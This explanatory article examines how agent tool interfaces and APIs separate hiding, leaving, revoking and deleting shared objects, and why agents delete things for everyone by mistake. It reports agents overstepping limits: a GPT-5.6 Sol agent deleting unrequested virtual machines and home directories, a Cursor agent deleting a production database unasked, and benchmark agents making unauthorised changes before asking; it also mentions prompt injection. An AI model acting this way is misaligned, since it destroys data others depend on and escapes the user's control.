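# Tool interfaces that make the audience of a removal explicit to AI agents

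## What can "remove" mean when other people share the thing?

When several people share a calendar, folder or group conversation, a removal can change what one person sees or what all of them have. Most such software gives each object an owner, a list of other people with access, and a separate view for each person, and "remove" can refer to a change in any of these. People using menus can usually tell from the menu item or a warning which kind of removal they are about to make. An AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks by calling software functions, works from a person's request and written descriptions of the available functions. Designers who want an agent to distinguish between kinds of removal therefore have to build the distinction into those functions or into a question the software asks the person before removing anything.

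Suppose Priya owns a calendar called "Launch" and shares it with 11 other people. She tells her AI agent to "remove the Launch calendar". Her request could mean at least four things.

Priya may want to remove Launch because her screen is crowded. *Hiding* an object takes it out of the user's own view. Launch disappears from Priya's list, but she keeps her access, and nothing changes for the 11 other people who share it.

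*Leaving* an object ends the user's own access or membership. If Priya leaves Launch, perhaps because she is moving to another team, she can no longer open it, but the others keep using it.

She may also want to *revoke* one colleague's access, which means ending that person's access while the object remains. The sentence alone hardly suggests this, because it names nobody, but an earlier message such as "Tom's contract ended on Friday" could supply the name.

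In another case, the launch is over and nobody needs the calendar. To *delete for all* means to destroy the object, or every copy of it, so that nobody has it. Priya and the other 11 people all lose Launch.

### The people an operation affects

These readings differ in whether they affect Priya's colleagues. The access matrix, which Butler Lampson introduced to computer security in 1971, makes that difference precise. It is a table with a row for each person, a column for each object, and in each cell the person's rights over the object. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman later built every change to such a table out of six primitive operations, including "delete r from (s,o)", which takes one right over an object away from one subject, and "destroy object o", which removes the object altogether.

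Write M[v, o] for the rights of person v over object o before an operation, and M′[v, o] for the rights afterwards. Write K[v, o] and K′[v, o] in the same way for any copy of the object that v holds. For an operation by user u on object o, the *affected people* are then

A(u, o) = { v ≠ u : M′[v, o] ≠ M[v, o] or K′[v, o] ≠ K[v, o] }

The audience of a removal is the people, other than the user, whose access to the object or copy of it changes. Copies matter mostly for messages, where each member of a conversation may have a copy on their phone and can lose it while remaining a member.

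The matrix records what people may do, not what their screens display, so hiding Launch changes no cell and the set is empty. Leaving deletes only the rights in Priya's own cell, and the set is again empty because the definition excludes her. Revoking Tom's access deletes the rights in his cell, so the set is {Tom}. Deleting the calendar for all deletes the whole column, so the set contains all 11 people who had rights in it.

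| Operation | What happens to Priya | Affected people | Does the calendar survive? | Who can reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide | Launch leaves her view; she keeps access | Nobody | Yes | Priya |
| Leave | She loses access | Nobody | Yes | Someone who still controls sharing |
| Revoke (Tom) | Nothing | Tom | Yes | Priya, or another person who controls sharing |
| Delete for all | She loses access | All 11 others | No | Nobody, unless the service keeps a trash |

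Survival needs its own column because it can't be inferred from who is affected. For instance, Apple lets a calendar's owner end sharing for everyone at once. If Priya did that with Launch, the same 11 people would lose it as if she had deleted it, but she would still have it and could share it again.

The "leave" row simplifies how real calendars work, since an owner in Google Calendar cannot simply leave. Since November 2025, each secondary calendar (roughly, any calendar beyond the one that comes with the account) has had a single data owner. Under the rules in Google's release notes, that person can hide the calendar but cannot remove it from their list. In January, Google (2026) described two options for an owner. They can delete the calendar permanently for all subscribers, or transfer it to someone else and then unsubscribe while the team keeps it. Priya therefore needs two operations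 to leave Launch, and the transfer affects the colleague who gains ownership. The definition counts that colleague, I think rightly, because they are now responsible for a team's calendar. An ordinary transfer also depends on the colleague, because Google changes the former owner's access to "Make changes and manage sharing" only once the new owner accepts.

When a calendar's owner leaves the organisation, rather than just the calendar, other people can lose access to it. Binghamton University's *How To Find the Owner of a Google Secondary Calendar and Transfer Ownership* warns staff that if an owner departs and the university deletes the account, the calendar is deleted too. In June, Google (2026) described the coming change in similar terms, with secondary calendars following "the lifecycle of their owner". If Priya resigned without transferring Launch, all 11 colleagues could lose the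 calendar, although nobody had asked to remove it.

### Audience and reversibility

Who loses something in a removal and who can put it back are separate questions, so whether a removal can be undone doesn't determine how large it is. Every combination occurs in calendars.

Hiding a calendar and unsubscribing from it both affect only the user who does it. The user can undo hiding alone, but to get back in after unsubscribing, they need the owner, or someone else with permission to manage sharing, to share the calendar with them again, according to Google's *Delete or unsubscribe from a calendar*.

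Deleting a meeting removes it for its guests too. The organiser can often restore it from the trash, but according to Google's *Delete an event*, guests then have to reply to the invitation again, and the meeting may have lost its room. If the user deletes "This and following events" in a recurring series, those meetings bypass the trash and are permanently deleted. Google's *Choose what others can do with your calendar* lists three levels of access that let other people restore or permanently delete trashed items, so a colleague might permanently delete a meeting before the organiser can restore it.

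Deleting a whole shared calendar causes both kinds of harm. University of Michigan's *Delete or Unsubscribe from a Google Calendar* marks the operation "Can't Be Undone" and warns that the other people who share the calendar lose it and its events.

A safeguard that checked only reversibility would therefore stop Priya from unsubscribing from a calendar, which affects nobody else, but might let her cancel a meeting for 40 guests because the event would stay in the trash. If it checked only the audience, it would not detect that she could not rejoin the calendar without help.

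### From Priya's sentence to the changed calendar

Agents reach calendars through *tools*, which are functions with a name, a description and a schema that lists the arguments they take. Many applications now connect models to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open-source standard for linking AI applications to external systems. The current revision is dated 2026-07-28, and *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) gave 30 March 2027 as the target for the next one.

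The protocol divides the work between two programs. The *host* is the application Priya types into. It runs the model and forwards the model's tool calls. The part of the host that implements the protocol is called the *client*. The *server* offers the tools and carries out the calls, in this case by passing them to a calendar service. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for consent and the conversation history, while each server has a narrow function.

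Suppose the server behind Priya's assistant offers two tools, one that lists calendars and one called `remove`, whose only argument is `calendar_id`. The client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns each tool's name, description and schema. The host gives these to the model together with Priya's sentence. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* calls this arrangement "model-controlled" because the model can select and invoke a tool based on the context and the user's request, although the specification recommends that a person be able to refuse the call.

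The model needs an identifier before it can remove anything, because the service does not file the calendar under the word "Launch". Google's calendar server has a `list_calendars` tool for this step, which Google's *MCP Tools Reference* recommends for turning a phrase such as "my family calendar" into the right identifier. The model selects the listing tool, the client sends the call, and the server's answer returns to the model by the same route. The model can now produce the call that matters, which the client sends in roughly this form:

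```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "remove",
    "arguments": { "calendar_id": "launch-calendar-id" }
  }
}
```

The server checks the argument and the user's permissions, then calls the calendar service. If the server connects `remove` to Google's ordinary deletion function, *Calendar.Calendars.Delete*, the only input it needs is a calendar identifier. Google's one-line description of the function is "Deletes a secondary calendar". The Launch calendar disappears for 12 people, the server reports success, and the assistant tells Priya that it has removed the calendar.

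Information about the audience was lost when the model wrote the second call. Whether Priya wanted to hide Launch, leave it, or delete it for everyone, the only removal call available was `remove("launch-calendar-id")`. The call also has no parameter for Tom's name, which it would need to revoke his access. Because these different intentions all produce the same request, no server can infer the intention from the request. The server's developer chose one meaning in advance, and the server applies it to every call.

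A careful model could still avoid the mistake by asking Priya what she meant, or by telling her that it can only delete. But it would need some reason to suspect that `remove` affects other people, and real descriptions may not provide one. Glama, a directory of MCP servers, lists a tool called *deleteCalendar* with the description "Remove a specific calendar from Apple Calendar using the calendar ID". The tool takes only that ID, and its success message is "Calendar deleted". Glama's *delete_calendar*, a tool for Google calendars, also requires only an identifier, and the only limit given in its instructions is that it cannot delete the primary calendar. Glama rates that description two out of five for disclosing behaviour and says it omits side effects, permissions and reversibility, but does not mention the other people who use the calendar.

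These two entries show that the design exists, but not how common it is. Google's own server avoids the problem because none of the eight tools listed in *Configure the Calendar MCP server* removes a calendar or changes who has access to it. An agent with only those tools could not properly carry out Priya's request under any interpretation. The tools do include `delete_event`, however, so an agent trying to help could presumably empty Launch by deleting its events one at a time.

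Permission checks do not repair the loss. They verify that Priya may delete Launch, not whether she meant to. If Tom sent the same request through his own assistant, Google would refuse it, because only the data owner can delete a secondary calendar. Priya is the data owner, so if her assistant misreads her sentence as a request to delete the calendar, the deletion goes through.

The server cannot read her sentence either. Under MCP's design principles, servers should not be able to read the whole conversation. This rule is sensible for privacy, but here it keeps the evidence of Priya's intention on the host's side. The list of the 11 people is in the calendar service, and a call to `remove` gives the server no reason to send it. To check her intention against the list, either the call has to include the intended scope, or the server has to send back the names before it acts.

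## How do existing services separate removal for one person from removal for everyone?

The developer who built Priya's `remove` tool had several calls to choose from. Google Calendar's programming interface (API), the set of requests that other software can send to the service, has separate methods for changing one user's list of calendars, changing who has access, and destroying a calendar. Google's API reference gives these four requests:

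```text
PATCH  /users/me/calendarList/{calendarId}    hide (with hidden set to true)
DELETE /users/me/calendarList/{calendarId}    take off the user's own list
DELETE /calendars/{calendarId}/acl/{ruleId}   revoke
DELETE /calendars/{calendarId}                delete for all
```

The second and fourth requests use the same verb and identifier. They differ only in the path, where `/users/me/calendarList/` limits the change to the requester's own list. A developer who wraps either request as `remove(calendar_id)` hides from the model the only part of the request that shows who would lose the calendar.

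### Four operations in Google Calendar

Google can offer these separate calls because it stores each calendar once and gives each user a list of entries that point to calendars. Google's *Concepts overview* gives the example of two users, Susan and Wei, who both have a team calendar on their lists. If Wei removes the team calendar from his list, Susan's entry still points to that calendar.

Hiding a calendar changes a setting in the user's own entry. Google's *Class CalendarListEntry*, a reference page for one of its code libraries, describes two such settings. `selected` controls whether the calendar's content appears on screen, and `hidden` takes the calendar off the visible list. Neither affects anyone else, and the user can reverse both. The default for `selected` is false, so if an assistant put a calendar back on Priya's list without setting `selected` to true, its events could be missing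 from her screen.

Taking a calendar off the list with `calendarList.delete` is harder to classify. Someone who unsubscribes needs the calendar to be shared with them again, which makes the removal sound like leaving. However, the API reference describes the method only as removing the calendar from the user's list. Google keeps access rules in a separate resource, and nothing in the method's description suggests that it changes them. The `calendarList.insert` method adds an existing calendar to the list, so an application that had kept the identifier could probably put the calendar back without anyone's help.

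This makes `calendarList.delete` something between hiding and leaving. To give up access altogether, a person would need to delete their own access rule, and according to Google's guide to sharing, only people with the `owner` role can change other users' access. The API has no separate method for an ordinary member to leave.

The word "owner" has two meanings in this API. Several people can hold the `owner` access role, which lets them manage a calendar's sharing. Launch has only one data owner, Priya, whose email address appears in the calendar's `dataOwner` field. Google warns developers in its library documentation (Debian's copy, *calendar_v3.calendarList.html*) that the two differ.

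Suppose Priya has given Tom the `owner` role so that he can manage sharing. An assistant that checks `accessRole` will find "owner" for both of them. Tom's assistant can take Launch off his list but can't delete it, while Priya's can delete it but can't take it off her list. If Priya's assistant tries the list removal first, Google will refuse. If it then tries the other `DELETE` request, 11 people will lose the calendar. Setting `hidden` instead would take the calendar off her screen without affecting them.

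Priya could also transfer the calendar before leaving, but her assistant probably can't do this for her through the API. The `transferOwnership` method requires an administrator's privilege, and Google's release notes direct other users to the Calendar interface. Unlike an ordinary transfer, the administrator's method sends no emails and needs no confirmation from the recipient, according to Google. An administrator's agent could therefore make a colleague responsible for Launch without that colleague's agreement.

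`acl.delete` removes one rule from the calendar's access control list. According to Google's *Acl*, a rule can apply to one user, a group, an entire domain or the public, so the number of people who lose access depends on how the owner shared the calendar. If Priya shared Launch with each colleague separately, deleting Tom's rule affects only Tom. If she shared it with a group that contains all 11, Tom has no rule of his own, and deleting the group's rule removes everyone. If Tom has his own rule and also belongs to the group, deleting his rule may leave him with access, so an assistant that reports "Tom no longer has access" after a successful `acl.delete` could be wrong.

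`calendars.delete`, the call behind Priya's `remove` tool, deletes a secondary calendar for everyone. Nobody can delete a primary calendar, but `calendars.clear` erases all of its events.

### Dropbox gives leaving its own call

Dropbox also stores a shared folder once and lets each member choose whether to *mount* it, which makes it appear among their own files. Dropbox's list of folder actions, which Rust Digger's *sharing folders.stone* reproduces, has separate entries for unmounting a folder, relinquishing one's own membership and ending sharing, and the corresponding API calls have equally specific names.

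`unmount_folder` takes the folder out of the current user's files. The user can mount it again later with `mount_folder`, according to a copy of the reference at Qodex's *unmount_folder*. Unmounted folders stay on a separate list, `list_mountable_folders`, and a staff member explained on Dropbox Community that an application can get the identifier it needs from that list. This is hiding in the sense used for Launch, and the user can undo it without asking anyone.

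`relinquish_folder_membership` ends the user's access. A staff member on Dropbox Community told a developer that the person who leaves cannot undo this and would need a new invitation to rejoin. A folder's owner cannot relinquish membership, according to Qodex's *relinquish_folder_membership*. This resembles Google's rule for data owners, and Dropbox likewise has a separate call, `transfer_folder`, to hand the folder to someone else.

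An application calls `remove_folder_member` to revoke another person's access. Educative's *Remove a Folder Member and Unshare it* says members with owner or editor rights can do this. `unshare_folder` ends sharing for everyone, but the owner keeps the folder, as with Apple's equivalent for calendars. An owner who wants to leave a folder and asks an assistant to "unshare the folder" would therefore remove everyone except themselves.

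The call for leaving also has an option, `leave_a_copy`, which determines whether the person who leaves keeps the files. Dropbox's *Class RelinquishFolderMembershipArg* lists the default as false. If the user sets it to true, they keep a separate copy that later changes to the shared folder should not affect. The option doesn't change who else the operation affects.

### When each person has a copy

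With Launch and the Dropbox folder, everyone refers to one stored object, so deleting it once breaks every reference. Messages and meeting invitations are often stored as a separate copy for each person.

In WhatsApp, for example, "Delete for me" removes a message from the user's own chat, while everyone else keeps their copies. "Delete for everyone" also sends an instruction to other people's phones to delete their copies. The sender can do this only for a limited time. Recipients may read the message before it is deleted, and WhatsApp warns that the deletion can fail without notifying the sender.

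In the notation used for Launch, if H is the set of people who hold a copy, deleting for all is meant to empty K′[v, o] for every v in H. It actually does so only for a subset S of H, the people whose software received the instruction and carried it out. If everyone instead views one shared object, the service can make the deletion succeed or fail for all of them together.

Telegram's `messages.deleteMessages` API method takes a list of messages and an optional `revoke` flag. By default, it deletes the messages only for the user. If the flag is set, it deletes them for the other participants too. This method applies to private chats and small groups, where Telegram keeps a separate message history for each participant. Channels and large groups each have a single shared history, so their method, `channels.deleteMessages`, always deletes for everyone and has no such flag. The same request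 to "delete that message" can therefore default to removal for one person in one chat and for everyone in another.

Google Calendar uses both models. The 11 people who share the Launch calendar all see the same calendar, but according to Google's guide, inviting someone to an event puts a copy on that person's own calendar. Guests can change the colour of their copy or add a reminder without affecting anyone else's. Someone can have a copy of a launch meeting without access to the Launch calendar, so a list of the calendar's members would not include every guest.

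Copies can also cross from one company's service to another's, and removing them is then less reliable. A developer on the forum of Nylas, a company that connects applications to calendars, described deleting meetings from a Google organiser's calendar (*Unable to delete Microsoft Outlook Events*). The meetings stayed in the guest's Outlook calendar, each marked "Canceled event:", but the developer needed them to disappear entirely. A support engineer answered that an application can't delete events from a calendar for which it has no credentials, so the guest would have to give it access or remove the events themselves.

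A reply on Microsoft's question-and-answer site describes a similar gap within Microsoft's own service, in which an organiser deletes an event through the API but attendees might still see it and not have received a cancellation notice. Both sources are individual support answers, and neither measures how often this happens. But they suggest that an assistant shouldn't report "deleted for everyone" when it knows only that the organiser's calendar accepted the request.

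### Calls whose reach depends on the caller

The Google Calendar API has only one method for deleting an event, `events.delete`, and its effect depends on who calls it. When the organiser deletes a meeting, it disappears for the guests too, but when a guest deletes it, everyone else keeps it and Google notifies the organiser that the guest has declined.

Suppose Priya organises a review for 40 people and Tom is one of the guests. Both tell their assistants to "delete the review", and each assistant can call `events.delete` with its user's calendar and the event's identifier. Tom's call leaves the meeting in place for everyone else, while Priya's removes it for everyone. Even if the tool's description is accurate and both assistants understand the request, neither can tell who will lose the meeting without checking who organised it.

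That check is possible because an event's data includes the organiser and the attendees. In the attendee list, Google uses a field called `self` to mark the entry for the calendar on which that copy of the event appears. An assistant can find that entry and see whether it is also marked `organizer`.

Microsoft Graph, the API for Microsoft's calendars, files and chats, has a `cancel` call for meetings as well as a general deletion call. Only the organiser can use `cancel`, which cancels the meeting and sends attendees a message. If a guest calls it, Graph returns an error. Both organisers and guests can use the deletion call, which also sends a cancellation when the organiser uses it on a meeting. A developer who wants a tool to cancel meetings therefore has a reason to prefer `cancel`, because it would fail if the tool mistook a guest for the organiser. With the deletion call, the same mistake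 would change who is affected.

Graph's call for hiding a chat, `hideForUser`, is even more explicit. Its name makes clear that the chat is hidden for one user, and the request includes that user's identity. The other members keep the chat and its messages, and `unhideForUser` makes the chat visible to the user again.

According to Google's reference, the `sendUpdates` option for deleting an event only controls which guests receive a notification. It accepts `all`, `externalOnly` or `none`, and a model could easily misread `none` as "delete this for nobody else". If Priya's assistant deleted the review with `none`, the guests would still lose the meeting and would be less likely to find out why. An older option, `sendNotifications`, also controls notifications and defaults to false, although Google warns that some emails might still be sent.

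### Deletions that spread to other objects

A deletion can also remove more than its caller expects when the object contains other items. In Google Drive, `files.delete` permanently deletes a file or folder, and deleting a folder also deletes everything inside it that the user owns. The owner can instead move an item to the trash by setting `trashed` to true, and then has 30 days to restore it. To end someone's access without deleting the file, Drive provides `permissions.delete`.

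Folders make it difficult to count the people affected. Suppose Priya keeps a private folder that contains a budget, and she has shared only the budget, with five colleagues. The folder's own permissions list nobody else, so a check on the folder finds no affected people. Deleting it nevertheless takes the budget away from five. If D(o) is the set of all objects that deleting o would destroy, including o itself, the full audience is

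A*(u, o) = ⋃ A(u, i), taken over every i in D(o)

Software has to find the affected people for each item that will be deleted, then combine the lists. If Priya uses `files.delete` on her folder, a spreadsheet in it that Tom owns will survive, because the call deletes only the contents that Priya owns.

The same spreading happens in calendars. Deleting the Launch calendar also deletes its events, and Google's API call has no option to keep them. *Deleting a calendar*, from the Russian internet company Yandex, explains that Yandex's calendar service moves the events to another calendar unless the user deselects that option. Someone who wants to delete the events too must also type the calendar's name.

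A calendar can also be deleted when its owner's account is deleted. In March, Google (2026) scheduled the change that ties calendars to their owners' accounts for a gradual rollout in organisations from 5 October. Google's June release lets administrators hand over individual calendars instead of everything a departing employee owns, and since July they have been able to filter a calendar list for calendars that belong to their organisation. An agent that closes accounts would need to include this handover, since a request to delete an account may not mention calendars.

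### The services compared

Google Calendar, Google Drive, Dropbox and Microsoft Graph mostly use separate API calls for different kinds of removal. Telegram uses a flag for private chats and small groups, and WhatsApp gives users two choices in a menu. The separation is incomplete in Google and Microsoft calendars, where deleting an event can cancel or decline it. Tool developers can keep these distinctions or merge them, so an agent may have fewer choices than the underlying API provides.

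| Service | Operation | Affected people | Default or restriction | Means of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Calendar | `calendarList.patch` with `hidden` | Nobody | Calendar stays on the list unless the caller sets `hidden` | Unset `hidden` |
| Google Calendar | `calendarList.delete` | Nobody | Google refuses it for the data owner | Add the calendar again, or ask someone to re-share it |
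| Google Calendar | `acl.delete` | People who had access only through that rule | One rule may cover a group, domain or the public | Create the rule again |
| Google Calendar | `calendars.delete` | Everyone else with access | Only the data owner can call it | None; deletion is permanent |
| Google Calendar | `events.delete` by the organiser | All guests | `sendUpdates` changes notifications only | Usually the trash, for 30 days |
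| Google Calendar | `events.delete` by a guest | Nobody loses the event; the organiser sees a decline | Same call as the organiser's | Ask the organiser for a new invitation |
| Dropbox | `unmount_folder` | Nobody | Membership continues | `mount_folder` |
| Dropbox | `relinquish_folder_membership` | Nobody | `leave_a_copy` is false; owners cannot use it | New invitation |
| Dropbox | `remove_folder_member` | The named member | Caller needs owner or editor rights | Invite the member again |
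| Dropbox | `unshare_folder` | All other members | The owner keeps the folder | Share it again |
| Telegram, private chats and small groups | `messages.deleteMessages` | Nobody without `revoke`; the other participants with it | `revoke` is off | None |
| Telegram, channels and large groups | `channels.deleteMessages` | All other members | Always deletes for everyone | None |
| WhatsApp | "Delete for me" | Nobody | User chooses from a menu | A brief undo |
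| WhatsApp | "Delete for everyone" | Others whose copies WhatsApp manages to delete | Available for a limited time | None |
| Microsoft Graph | `hideForUser` | Nobody | The request identifies the user | `unhideForUser` |
| Microsoft Graph | `cancel` on an event | All attendees | Organiser only | New invitation |
| Google Drive | `files.update` with `trashed` | Everyone else with access, at the latest when the trash empties | Owner only, for files outside shared drives | Restore within 30 days |
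| Google Drive | `files.delete` | Everyone else with access to the file, or to the user's own files in the folder | Skips the trash | None |
| Google Drive | `permissions.delete` | People who had access only through that permission | The file remains | Share it again |

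## How do agents come to remove something for everyone by mistake?

Suppose the developer of Priya's calendar server adds a `hide_calendar` tool alongside the one that deletes a calendar for everyone. When Priya asks her assistant to "remove the Launch calendar", it can now hide the calendar for her alone, but it can still choose the delete tool and remove Launch for 11 colleagues as well.

That would be an error of *scope*, because the assistant acts on the right calendar but affects some people Priya did not mean to affect. Deleting another calendar with a similar name would be an error of *target*. The assistant might also delete Launch because an outsider had planted an instruction in a meeting invitation, an attack known as *prompt injection*.

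*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) likewise separates attacks from mistakes that an agent makes while carrying out a reasonable plan. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company's September model resisted planted instructions with an average success rate of 99.79%. That result is about attacks, so it can't show how Astra would interpret an ambiguous "remove" from Priya herself.

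In some well-known cases, the agent deleted the wrong thing. In July 2026, users reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship model, had deleted their files. According to The Decoder, OpenAI explained that the model had tried to point `$HOME`, which holds the location of a user's home directory, to a temporary directory and had deleted the home directory by mistake. The model could have deleted only the temporary directory, but a tool that distinguished "for me" from "for everyone" would not have prevented the mistake.

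### Requests that match the wider tool

A model chooses a tool by comparing the request with the names and descriptions of the available tools. "Remove the calendar" is close in meaning to "delete the calendar", and neither phrase mentions other people.

*Tool Attention Is All You Need* (2026) gives some idea of how often similar tools cause trouble. It describes a system that shows a model only the tools relevant to each request. The system failed on 29 tasks, or 5.8%. In 14 of them, the request matched several tools with similar meanings. Poor descriptions, including cryptic old names, caused another seven, and rewriting the descriptions fixed six of those.

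Better descriptions would therefore help an assistant that didn't know what `delete_calendar` does, but they can't show what Priya meant. For the 14 ambiguous requests, the assistant needed to ask the user a question, but the language model that graded the runs marked such questions as failures. It would have failed an assistant that asked Priya which removal she wanted. The sample is also small, and it doesn't show how many of the requests involved removing anything.

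The user's wording can lead an agent to delete things even when the request contains no verb like "remove". *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) examines harm caused by computer-operating agents when they respond to innocent requests. In 100 cases, 22.9% of those it classifies, the request emphasised a "clean", "tidy" or "minimal" result, and the agent deleted or reset things to achieve it. Another 41 cases involved instructions to copy or synchronise files, which agents sometimes carried out by moving the originals. Moving a file out of a shared folder can remove it for the other members too.

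The study was designed to elicit harm, so its percentages describe the causes of failures but are little help in estimating how often ordinary requests lead to them. Still, Priya might well say "tidy up my calendars and keep only the ones I use." That request gives an assistant a reason to remove Launch but doesn't mention her colleagues.

### When the narrow operation is missing or fails

When Google refuses to remove the Launch calendar from its data owner's list, a cautious assistant would tell Priya, but a persistent one might try to get around the refusal by calling `calendars.delete`.

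OpenAI documented a similar substitution during its own use of GPT-5.6. According to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, a user approved the removal of three named virtual machines (computers simulated in software). When the agent couldn't find them, it chose three others without asking, stopped the processes running on them and force-deleted coding workspaces, possibly destroying uncommitted work before the user objected. It would have been safer to report that the named machines were missing.

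Here the agent acted on the wrong target, but the same behaviour could equally lead it to remove the right item for too many people. According to eWeek, OpenAI warned in the model's system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) that it could become overly persistent and assume it may do anything nobody has explicitly prohibited. An assistant that assumes this would have no reason to stop when the narrow removal failed.

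Sometimes an agent can't tell whether removing something for one user failed. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) distinguishes what happened in the outside world from what the calling software observed. If a connection drops after the service has acted but before its answer arrives, the caller doesn't know the outcome. Suppose this happens when Tom's assistant removes a shared folder from his view. Repeating the call would probably be harmless. But if the assistant concludes that the call doesn't work and tries a broader one, it may delete the folder for everyone, even though the first call had already done what Tom wanted.

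Trofimov and Novikov catalogue eight ways in which outside effects can end up inconsistent with an agent's task. They exclude planning errors such as booking the wrong city, so the catalogue doesn't measure how often agents misread a request to remove something, but it helps explain why restoring an object may not repair the mistake. They use the term *phantom compensation* for cases where an agent reverses its own action after someone else has already responded to it. If Priya's assistant deletes a review meeting for 40 guests and then restores it, a guest may already have accepted another meeting at that time.

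### Defaults and facts that nobody checks

A developer might combine several kinds of removal in one tool, `remove(calendar_id, scope)`, and make `scope` optional. If the default is "everyone", a model that omits the argument deletes the Launch calendar for everyone, just as if it had explicitly requested that. The server receives a valid request, and the model never has to choose a scope.

*More Vulnerable than You Think* (2025) tests whether an agent recovers from mistakes inserted into its partly completed task, including a wrong tool, an empty parameter and a wrong parameter value. But recovery is only useful if the mistaken call did no lasting harm. If the audience argument defaults to "everyone", omitting it produces no error message, and by the time the agent notices the result, the calendar has been removed for everyone. There appear to be no direct measurements of how often unsafe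 defaults cause wide removals.

An agent can also supply every argument correctly without reading the access list to find out who shares the object.

An incident at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, shows how much damage a mistaken removal can do. On 24 April 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding application Cursor was working in a staging environment, a version of a system meant for testing. It tried to fix a credentials problem by deleting a storage volume through the API of Railway, the company's cloud provider. According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, the volume held the live database and its backups, and the most recent surviving restore point was months old.

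Many of the people who lost data had no connection with the agent. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that founder Jer Crane described lost reservations and new sign-ups, and customers who could not find records for people arriving to collect their cars.

Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) quotes the agent's reply to the engineers. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only" and had not checked whether other environments shared the volume. A model's explanation of its own behaviour may not be accurate, but this one fits the sequence of events. It describes an error of scope, in which the agent deleted the volume it meant to but was wrong about who depended on it.

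Whether the agent had a narrower operation available depends on what it was trying to do. Crane said that Railway's deletion call could not be limited to one environment, so the agent apparently could not have used it to delete the volume for staging alone. But fixing a credential problem did not require deleting anything. Business Today says that the agent misread an instruction to "clean up unused resources", while the agent's answer in the same article says that nobody had asked it to delete anything. Techzine's account supports the agent's answer.

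*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses reports of agents damaging files and concludes that neither users nor agents can reliably recognise what a tool call will do to a filesystem. Deletion appears in 39% of the reports, and 42% involve harm outside the project the agent was working on. In the reports that show when the user found out, 83% of users noticed immediately, 10% noticed later and 8% remained unaware. Because the figures cover only harms that somebody reported, they probably understate the share that nobody notices. Discovery could take longer in a shared folder, because the person who gave the instruction may not be the one who misses the file.

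### An owner's permission

`events.delete` removes an event for more people when an organiser calls it than when a guest does. If a developer tests an assistant only from a guest's account, the assistant can behave safely in those tests but delete events for many more people once an organiser uses it.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), a study of agents that edit shared files and settings, distinguishes ownership from *modification scope*, the set of resources that an agent's current task allows it to change. An agent may own a file that it has no reason to change for its current task, so permission to make a change doesn't show that the change is part of the task.

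Even a correct list of resources would not prevent the mistake in Priya's case. She named the Launch calendar, so it is on the list, and under that list the assistant may either hide it or delete it. To prevent the mistake, a rule would have to specify which operation she had authorised or whom it could affect.

### What the benchmarks measure

In 2023, Ruan and colleagues released ToolEmu, a test in which a language model imitates the tools so an agent can make dangerous calls without consequences. Even the safest agent failed 23.9% of the time, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*. In 2024, Trivedi and colleagues introduced AppWorld, which simulates a set of applications and checks them for unexpected changes after the agent finishes.

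No study appears to isolate removal "for me" from removal "for everyone". The closest is *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), which introduces SABENCH, a set of 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. Each task specifies the changes that the user's request authorises. If W is the set of changes the agent makes and P the set it has permission to make, including minor bookkeeping such as marking an email as read, then the *collateral damage* is

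CD = W \ P

Collateral damage means every change in W that isn't in P. A program computes it from a record of the agent's calls, without using another language model as a judge. For example, the calendar tools include both `cancel_occurrence` and `cancel_series`. If a user asks an agent to cancel one meeting and it cancels the whole series, the agent causes collateral damage even though the requested meeting is gone.

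The researchers ran 11 models once on each task and found unauthorised changes in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs. The rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. The models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 but not GPT-5.6 or Astra.

The paper emphasises that 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal also caused collateral damage. That figure includes every run on 45 deliberately ambiguous tasks, because these have no goal to achieve and each run counts as a success whatever the agent does. On the 156 clear tasks, 60 of the 1,477 successful runs (4.1%) included an unauthorised change.

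On clear tasks that authorised at least one change, the researchers flagged 148 unauthorised changes. Of these, 103 affected an object that the user had not authorised the agent to touch, and the other 45 were extra operations on an authorised object. Deleting Launch after a request to hide it would be among the 45, but so would many other unrequested changes to the right object, so 45 out of 148 isn't a rate of overly wide removals. The paper gives no separate count of agents that cancelled a series when the user meant one meeting.

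The strictness of the permission rule also affects what the benchmark can detect. A looser rule that allows any extra operation on an authorised object lowers the overall rate only slightly, from 15.2% to 13.3%, but it would also allow the deletion of Launch.

SABENCH does not test one of the causes described above, because every model received the full state of the simulated office with the request and did not have to look up who shared an object. An assistant connected to a real calendar often starts with much less information, and the benchmark does not measure how many more mistakes this would cause.

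### Agents that act instead of asking

Ambiguous requests produced the highest error rate in SABENCH. In one task, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but Alice sent two emails with that subject. Every model had instructions to ask a short question if a request was ambiguous. In 38.8% of runs on such tasks, the agent made a change before asking. When the ambiguous object belonged to a larger structure, such as an email thread or a recurring series, the rate was 76.1%, although that figure comes from only eight tasks.

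Human judges did not always agree with the benchmark's labels. They reached a clear majority on 13 of the tasks labelled ambiguous, and thought that 10 of those 13 needed clarification. Some of the agents' supposed errors may therefore be guesses that a reasonable assistant would have made.

The researchers also told three of the models to stop and ask before making any change visible outside the organisation or any change to something the user had not named. On 115 tasks, this reduced collateral damage by 52% to 71%, but task completion fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. The 115 tasks included all 45 ambiguous ones, which always count as complete, so the whole drop came from the other 70, where completion fell by about 21 to 27 points.

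This instruction would not have protected Launch either. Priya named the calendar and her colleagues work in the same organisation, so neither condition would have made the assistant ask. An instruction for shared objects would need to mention other people's access.

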